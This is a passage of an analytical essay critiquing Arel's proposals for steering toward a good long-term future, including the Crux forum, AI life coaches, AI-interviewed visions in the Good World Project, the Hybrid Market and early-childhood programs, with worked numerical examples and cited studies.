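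Epoch could catch the exaggeration because it could measure the gain. Nobody can measure the gain from a strategy meant to produce benefits over thousands of years, so errors in a confident report on macrostrategy would be much harder to spot. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to this situation. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both answers.

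These limits may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, that length has reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work, and models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Two newer models also did better on Epoch's test, though they already had information about the human technique. Arel has good reason to prepare for much better AI researchers, but the case for trusting current ones with questions that lack checkable answers is weaker.

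Having a model check its own work might not help enough. *Imagining and building wise machines* argues that AI particularly struggles with metacognition, which includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and taking other perspectives. Suppose a model's first draft is wrong 10% of the time, and a check by the same model catches four-fifths of the errors it is able to detect. If two-thirds of the errors come from blind spots that the draft and the check share, the error rate falls only to about 7.3%. This is a 27% cut, just short of the 28% that all-round research needed in the earlier example. More checks by the same model could not bring the rate below 6.7%. Different models, or people with different training, would probably share fewer blind spots.

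Arel emphasizes that AI can generate far more hypotheses than people can, but people would still have to test them. Reviewing and testing were already the slow stages in the software study by Demirer and colleagues, and a strategy researcher can't run a strategy to see whether it works, the way a programmer can run code.

Arel also calls comprehensive reflection unusually robust, because by definition it means trying to act correctly on every important factor at once. But trying doesn't make success likely, and a mistake in such a broad strategy can do damage across all those factors. Arel's point about cluelessness applies here too. If nobody can foresee how better governance would affect the other factors, it is hard to see how anyone can foresee the effects of much faster strategy research, which might help a would-be dictator as much as a constitutional convention. Reflection is fairly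 safe while it only produces advice that people can reject, but Deep Reflection also includes acting on the result.

### Crux

For human researchers, Arel proposes a forum called Crux, which Dony Christie was building when Arel described it in October 2025. Each user may post one idea a day, which must be important for the long-term future, affect what people should do, and not already be well known. The title states the idea in a short sentence, and the whole post takes one to five minutes to read. An AI ghostwriter asks the user questions and helps shorten the text. Objections and refinements go underneath as "sub-cruxes".

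Arel imagines hundreds of researchers posting every day. If 300 did, reading every post would take 25 hours a day at five minutes each, and still five hours at one minute each. People would therefore have to rely mostly on the ratings to choose what to read.

Users rate each idea from 0 to 11, although Arel wants them to treat 0 and 11 as taboo. A vote carries more weight if the user's early ratings have matched what the community eventually decided, an approach modeled on the investor Ray Dalio's "believability-weighted" decisions. Arel hopes this will reward people who notice important ideas before others do.

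The system can also reward people for guessing what others will think. Suppose an idea deserves a 9 but looks strange, so nine of ten users give it a 4 and one gives it a 9. With equal weights, the average is 4.5. The dissenter is 4.5 points away from it, while everyone else is half a point away. Arel gives no formula, but if a user's weight is inversely proportional to their distance from the average, each of the nine now has nine times the dissenter's influence. If the same split happens again, the average falls to 4.06 because the one user who rated the idea correctly now counts for less.

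Arel would answer that the long-term rating matters most, and a dissenter gains if the others later agree. This works when new evidence arrives from outside the forum, but for many questions about the far future none will arrive soon. Until then, the forum compares its users only with each other. Weighting people by how accurately they forecast events that can be checked within a year or two would be safer, although that skill may not extend to moral questions. The forum could also ask outside experts to rate a random sample of old posts.

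*If researchers shared their #1 idea daily, we'd navigate existential challenges* (Arel, 2026) announced the soft launch of Crux on 14 January 2026, with one post a day, a limit of 1,111 words, and comments as sub-cruxes. The announcement doesn't mention weighted votes or the weekly prizes that Arel had hoped to offer. He promised to write one crux every day, and his post on primary cruxes followed within hours. The next post on his EA Forum list is from 1 April, though he may have continued on Crux itself. In a later comment about a similar project, Arel wrote that building such tools with AI might now be "quite trivial" and that the main obstacle was getting people to use them, which he had struggled with on Crux. A better rating formula would not have solved this, because a forum is useful only once other people are on it. A weekly exchange among ten researchers who already read one another's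 work might have been an easier start.

### From ideas to projects

Even with a good strategy, someone has to decide which organizations to start. Arel's research pipeline copies that of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organization that searches systematically for promising charities and trains people to found them. He calls his version a very rough draft, and its numbering skips Stage 3.

| Stage | Ideas | Hours |
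|---|---|---|
| 0. Set the criteria | – | 30 |
| 1. Generate ideas | 200–300 | 50 |
| 2. Prioritize quickly | about 50 | 120–150 |
| 4. Consult experts | about 10 | 100 |
| 5. Study in depth | about 5 | 250 |
| 6. Write launch plans | 2–4 | 5–30 |

The hours add up to between 555 and 610, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Some stages look too short. At Stage 4 the researcher interviews at least one expert on each idea, spends 90 minutes on each of up to six "killer" uncertainties, and looks for flaws in the assumptions. Ten ideas with six uncertainties each would take 90 of the 100 hours, leaving an hour per idea for everything else. Writing four plans in five hours at Stage 6 would allow 75 minutes for each, though each plan covers two years and includes monthly milestones, staffing and funding.

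One of the pipeline's best features is that the researcher decides in advance what would rule an idea out. An idea must raise the chance of comprehensive reflection by a set percentage, which Arel leaves as "X", without increasing existential risk. But nobody knows how to measure, say, a two-point rise in that chance, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship can often use evidence such as deaths prevented per dollar. A researcher could instead choose observable outcomes, such as whether a government adopts a review period before an irreversible decision, and then argue separately that these lead to reflection.

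A fellowship would also use the pipeline as its method. Over 16 weeks, each cohort would study the theory and learn to use AI for research, and each fellow would generate and evaluate 100 to 200 interventions. Afterwards, fellows could launch an intervention, become researchers or teach the next cohort. Twenty fellows would produce 2,000 to 4,000 ideas, many of them duplicates, so it might be better for several fellows to examine the same few ideas independently.

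As evidence of demand, Arel cites an EA Forum debate in which 366 people slightly favored improving futures in which humanity survives over raising the chance that it survives. This shows some interest among forum users, but not that they would change careers. Arel has since said he is designing a "flourishing futures fellowship" with a module on space governance. Running one cohort would cost little and show more about demand than the debate did.

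### Human-AI symbiosis

Excellent strategy research won't help if people can't judge it or don't want to act on it. Arel thinks society has a limited ability to slow AI, so people should also speed up their own development. He would put values and wisdom first, then wellbeing, then agency, meaning people's ability to direct their own lives. He calls the approach human-AI symbiosis, loosely after the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis".

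Arel proposes an AI "mega-coach" that would help people live up to their own ideals rather than chase short-term pleasures. It would rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without further training. Each person would give it a database of their goals, values, routines, working habits and relationships, perhaps with recordings from a wearable device. Arel also suggests AI therapists trained on records of which treatments worked, and filters that reduce the day's news and research to a personal briefing.

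Other tools concern values more directly. An AI could lead a dialogue that helps someone notice that two of their goals conflict, show them what different moral views would mean in practice, or forecast how satisfied reaching a goal would make them. People would share their best prompts and methods on a platform like GitWise, which Arel first proposed in July 2024. Personal AIs could also talk to one another to find collaborators or settle conflicts.

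Arel hopes that better tools will make people wiser, that wiser people will design better tools, and that this loop will counterbalance AI's improvement of itself. The two loops are unlikely to run at similar speeds. If the doubling that Kinniment and colleagues measured continued for three years, AI could handle tasks about a thousand times as long as today's, while a person would still have the same number of hours to think. But people may not need to match AI's ability. A patient can choose well between treatments without being a surgeon, provided that the advice is honest and the patient knows what they want. Values dialogues might help people work out what they want, but they do little to guarantee that the advice is honest.

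Privacy is an obvious problem, and Arel says little about it. A database of this kind would let a thief, an employer or a government learn nearly everything about its owner. It would also describe the owner's friends and family, who never agreed to take part, and a wearable recorder would pick up everyone nearby. Matching people by "deep personal data", as Arel suggests, requires some of the data to leave the owner's control. Keeping the database on the owner's device and sharing only specific answers would reduce the risk but make the coach and the matching less effective.

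Dependence is harder to fix, because the coach could work as intended and still cause it. Someone whose AI filters their news, plans their day and forecasts which goals will satisfy them may get more done while losing practice at deciding for themselves. The forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. If a coach predicts that a person will be happier as a teacher and then encourages that choice every day for a year, the person's later satisfaction is poor evidence that the coach understood them. If millions of people used the same coach, it might reduce the variety of values that viatopia is supposed to protect.

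Arel parodied such a relationship on 1 April 2026, when he announced a "Human-AI Symbiosis Movement" whose members have a chatbot hypnotize them every day until their wills are synchronized. The post, which calls the movement "explicitly a cult", is an April Fools' joke about "AI psychosis", in which chatbots draw people into delusions. On the same date a year earlier, Arel had announced an effective-altruist sperm and egg bank.

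A trial could test whether people become dependent on AI coaches. Researchers could give coaches to half of a group of volunteers for six months, then take them away and compare how well both halves handle unfamiliar decisions and explain their reasons. If the coached half did better, that would be evidence that the tool had improved their judgment rather than replaced it.

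## Changing how society forms and rewards its values

Besides AI coaches for individuals, Arel has three proposals for whole societies: a project that asks everyone what future they want, a market that pays people for doing good, and a movement to raise children differently. All three rest on his view that moral progress is the most important part of viatopia.

### Why values come first

Arel takes his argument from the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead. A society with good values but poor institutions still wants to improve and can look for ways to do it, while one with bad values may keep getting better at pursuing them until nobody is left who wants to change course.

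Arel's claim that people with the right values "can always figure out how to achieve them" isn't quite true, because some factual mistakes are permanent too. For example, kind and thoughtful people might all move their minds into computers because they wrongly believe the copies will be conscious, and then nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Bad values can also be less stable than Arel suggests. Someone who ignores animal suffering because they think animals feel no pain may change their mind when they see the evidence. The values that can trap a society are mostly those that make people stop listening. This supports an idea Arel learned from MacAskill, that people should pursue whatever turns out to be good instead of committing to what currently seems good.

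Arel's chicken-and-egg problem is how to measure moral progress without knowing its direction. Researchers can partly solve it by judging how people form their views, checking whether they know the relevant facts, can state the other side's case fairly, and still hold the same view a year later. But an educated slaveholder in 1850 might have passed all three tests. The enslaved had no say, so researchers should also check whether everyone affected had one, though animals never can. People also hold moral views partly to gain status, and few will admit it, so the reasons they give may not be their real ones.

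Arel lists 19 values, or groups of values, that he thinks are worth promoting. Some, such as truth-seeking, free speech and keeping options open, are necessary for reflection. Others are closer to conclusions of reflection, such as sensitivity to scale and giving equal weight to people distant in space or time. Many thoughtful people believe instead that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The list omits justice, loyalty and tradition. A society that reflected on the basis of this list would probably end up longtermist, because the list already contains most of longtermism's premises.

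A useful test for each value is whether people could reject it and still go on reflecting. They could do so without sensitivity to scale, but hardly without open-mindedness. A list limited to the values that reflection requires would be much shorter and easier for Arel's opponents to accept. It would also fit better with his statement that choosing the exact values to aim for requires continuing collective deliberation.

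MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that Enlightenment thinkers did enormous good by helping to create the social and institutional framework of the modern era, and that effective altruists could contribute to a second Enlightenment for the age of artificial general intelligence. Arel used a similar phrase in the title of a post on 11 September 2026, *Questions for the "New Enlightenment" in the Age of AGI*. The first Enlightenment is better evidence for encouraging open argument than for promoting a list of approved values. John Locke, for example, wrote about natural liberty but held shares in a slave-trading company, and later generations used ideas like his against slavery.

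### The Good World Project

The Good World Project is Arel's plan for finding out what people want. Most people have values, but few could describe a good society in writing, so an AI would interview them, aloud if they prefer. It would ask what they care about, what frustrates them about the present and what excites them about the future. It would then suggest worlds they might like, drawing on utopian fiction, philosophy and institutional designs, and adjust its suggestions based on their reactions. Finally, it would write up each person's vision in a form such as a story or policy proposal, and revise it until the person was satisfied.

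The results would go into "Utopedia", a wiki with a page for each element of these visions, such as a voting system or a technology. Readers could vote on elements and combine them in new ways. A chart would show which elements depend on others. A permanent organization would keep Utopedia up to date, help people with conflicting visions find common ground, and turn promising elements into projects through Arel's research pipeline. Arel expects people to support a future they helped design, and their visions would also add to his menu of designs for leaders.

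Recombining popular elements can produce a world that most people dislike. Suppose that five people vote on free migration, public ownership of robots and a ban on AI judges. Two want all three. The others each want only one, and each picks a different one. Each element wins by three votes to two, but three of the five people voted against two of the three elements in the resulting world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in the 1970s. Utopedia would therefore need votes on whole worlds as well as on their parts.

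### What trials of AI-assisted deliberation have found

AI can already interview people on a large scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic (2026) used its model Claude to interview people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. The sample was unrepresentative, because all of them were Claude users who had volunteered. Arel's project would begin with a similar problem, because he suggests starting with AI researchers, effective altruists and futurists.

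Some evidence also suggests that AI can combine different views. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put people in Britain into small groups and asked them to write their opinions on a public question. A model drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members criticized them, and the model revised them. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

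A looser exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. According to Jigsaw, the Google unit that supplied the AI analysis, nearly 8,000 residents voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years, and more than 80% of voters agreed with each of 2,370 ideas. This is encouraging, but voters could agree easily because they didn't have to give up one idea to get another.

Both exercises measured agreement, which is different from moral progress. A group can agree on something terrible, especially if the people it would harm are absent. The results support Arel's hope that AI can help large numbers of people express and combine their views, but nobody has shown that their values improve in the process.

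The AI might also lead people toward its own ideas. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

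Arel's interviews would be somewhere between the two. The interviewer isn't supposed to persuade anyone, but people would be concentrating on the subject and inviting suggestions. They might also be easier to influence, because most people have thought less about ideal societies than about economic policy. Drafting adds another risk. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favored one side leaned toward that side in both their writing and their answers to a later survey.

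Interviewing more people would not remove the bias introduced by the AI's questions. Suppose 50% of people would want free migration between societies, but the AI's questions raise this to 53%. With a million interviews, the standard error from random sampling is 0.05 percentage points, so the bias is 60 times as large. The project could measure the bias by randomly assigning people to interviewers built on different models, and by having one group describe their visions before hearing any suggestions.

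### The Hybrid Market

Arel has published only about a page on each of his other two proposals, although he had planned twelve. His list of posts on 23 September 2026 still included neither full essay.

Arel's Hybrid Market is meant to correct for externalities, the side effects that ordinary markets leave out of prices. For example, a factory doesn't usually pay for all the illness that its smoke causes, and a researcher who prevents a pandemic earns almost nothing from the people who stay healthy. People still buy and sell in the Hybrid Market, but an AI estimates all the side effects of each transaction, including those in the far future. Organizations that do good receive a currency called "happies", which Arel ties to improvements in people's subjective wellbeing, and organizations that do harm pay a penalty. Owners must also rent their assets continually, and the average return across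 the market is zero, so people can't generally get rich just by owning things.

Arel compares the rent to a Harberger tax, under which owners declare what their property is worth, pay a percentage of that value every year, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Suppose the tax is 5% and a furniture maker has a workshop worth $200,000 to them. If they declare $100,000, they pay $5,000 a year instead of $10,000, but may have to sell the workshop for half of what it is worth to them. If they declare $400,000, they will probably keep it but pay $20,000 a year.

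The tax encourages owners to declare honest prices only if the rate is right. Let t be the tax rate and B the chance that someone would pay the honest price in a given year. Declaring one dollar more than the honest price earns the owner about B dollars on average from a higher sale price and costs t dollars in tax. Honesty is therefore best when B = t, which here means a one-in-twenty chance of a buyer each year. If buyers are rarer, owners will declare too little.

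The Hybrid Market adds payments for side effects. With invented numbers, and leaving out the cost of borrowing, the furniture maker might compare with a rival who wants the workshop to make air filters as follows:

| Dollars per year | Furniture maker | Air-filter maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Tax on the workshop | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| AI's estimate of side effects | −9,000 | +15,000 |
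| Total | −3,000 | +17,000 |

The rival can afford to buy the workshop even though it would earn less there in an ordinary market, which is an attraction of Arel's idea. But the outcome depends on the AI's estimates, which are plausible here only because people can measure solvent fumes and cleaner air.

Effects on the far future are much harder to measure. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, changing the chance of reaching it by one in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Nobody can tell whether making furniture raises or lowers the chance by that much, yet a guess about it would outweigh everything else in the furniture's price. The market would need to limit how much such effects count, and better forecasting wouldn't settle where to set the limit, because that is a moral decision.

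Arel proposes that humans choose the values and AI predicts which projects serve them. This resembles futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies. Bad forecasters lose money in betting markets when the bets pay out, but a bet on the year 3000 would pay out too late to correct anyone.

Arel expects the market to rely on proxies for long-term goods, such as an index of existential risk, and he cites carbon markets as a precedent, but their record is discouraging. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that plants that could earn credits for destroying waste gases began producing more of those gases. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) estimated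 that only about 6% of the credits expected from the forest projects it studied represented real additional reductions. Existential risk is also far harder to measure than carbon. A laboratory that earned happies for containing dangerous viruses might likewise have a reason to create more of them.

Arel also says the system needs no state coordination, but it seems to need some. The furniture maker would lose money in the Hybrid Market, so it would prefer to stay in the ordinary one. If joining is voluntary, beneficial firms will join and harmful ones will stay away, leaving few penalties to fund the rewards. Someone therefore has to make the system compulsory, and whoever controls the AI could then ruin an opponent by raising the opponent's estimated harms. Several competing models and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but someone would still have to decide which model to believe.

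People would choose which indices matter most through their investments, so the rich would have more influence. If one person has $50 million and 99 others have $100,000 each, that person would have about 83% of the influence. The rent should shrink large fortunes over time, but until then rich people could help decide what counts as valuable, including whether their own businesses do. It would be fairer to give everyone an equal yearly allowance to spend on indices, separate from their savings.

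Arel admits that the Hybrid Market would be a "heavy lift" and would probably need AGI, or at least very good forecasting AI, to be easy to implement. A city could try a much smaller version now by choosing one harm it can measure, such as air pollution, and paying firms that reduce it with money from firms that cause it.

### The Children's Movement

The Children's Movement would try to improve values when they first form. Arel lists 14 measures, including free training for parents, longer paid leave, therapists and personal advocates for children, better pay for childcare workers, an end to physical and emotional abuse, and education in systems thinking and civic engagement. He would also extend the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but never ratified. He calls these proposals a proof of concept and wants researchers to test them.

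As evidence, Arel says studies show a return of $4 to $12 per dollar invested in good early childhood programs. He doesn't name the studies, but the upper end matches the best-known one, which compared 58 poor children who attended the Perry Preschool in Michigan in the 1960s with 65 who did not. *The rate of return to the HighScope Perry Preschool Program* (Heckman, Moon and colleagues, 2010) estimates a benefit of roughly $7 to $12 per dollar, much of it from lower crime. *Comparative benefit–cost analysis of the Abecedarian program and its policy implications* (Barnett and Masse, 2007) estimates about $2.50 for a similar program in North Carolina. Both programs were small and intensive, and few of the Perry children would otherwise have gone to preschool.

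Larger programs have had mixed results. In *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior through sixth grade*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families in Tennessee who had applied to preschools that had too few places and admitted children at random. By sixth grade, the children who had received a place had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than the others. In *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023) also studied places awarded by lottery. They found no clear effect on test scores, but preschool raised the share of children who went to college straight after high school by about 8 percentage points. Arel's figures therefore describe some of the best programs, and a national program could return much less.

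Longer parental leave has a similar problem. In *A Flying Start?*, Carneiro, Løken and Salvanes (2015) found that children born after Norway introduced four months of paid leave in 1977 were less likely to drop out of high school. In *What Is the Case for Paid Maternity Leave?*, Dahl, Løken and colleagues (2016) found that Norway's later extensions had little benefit for children. The first few months may matter most, in which case adding leave would help children in a country that has none but not in one that already offers a year.

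Test scores and crime are poor measures of values, and better evidence is available for this part of Arel's argument. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2018) tested a course that taught Turkish schoolchildren to imagine their future selves. The children made more patient choices, and still did so almost three years later. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) found that a year with a mentor made German schoolchildren more altruistic and trusting, and that the effect lasted at least two years after the program ended. These results suggest that schools and mentors can teach some of what Arel wants, though waiting a week for a treat is very different from caring about people a million years from now.

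If such programs work, they again raise the problem of prejudging reflection. In the first essay of *Building Cooperative Viatopia*, Arel hopes to produce adults for whom longtermist interventions "seem obvious and natural". A religious sect could hope for the same with its doctrines, and young children can't easily object. Teaching children to weigh evidence and cooperate is much easier to defend than teaching them to be longtermists. If that teaching works, some of them will reject Arel's views as adults.

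The movement may also be too slow. A child who starts preschool at four in 2027 will be seven if transformative AI arrives in 2030, and won't turn 18 until 2041. Arel responds that humans should remain the main source of values for a long time after advanced AI arrives, so that values can evolve gradually. The children would then be old enough to take part, but only if the adults of 2030 leave the important decisions open. Training for parents could work sooner, because it might change how today's adults think as well as how they raise their children. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.
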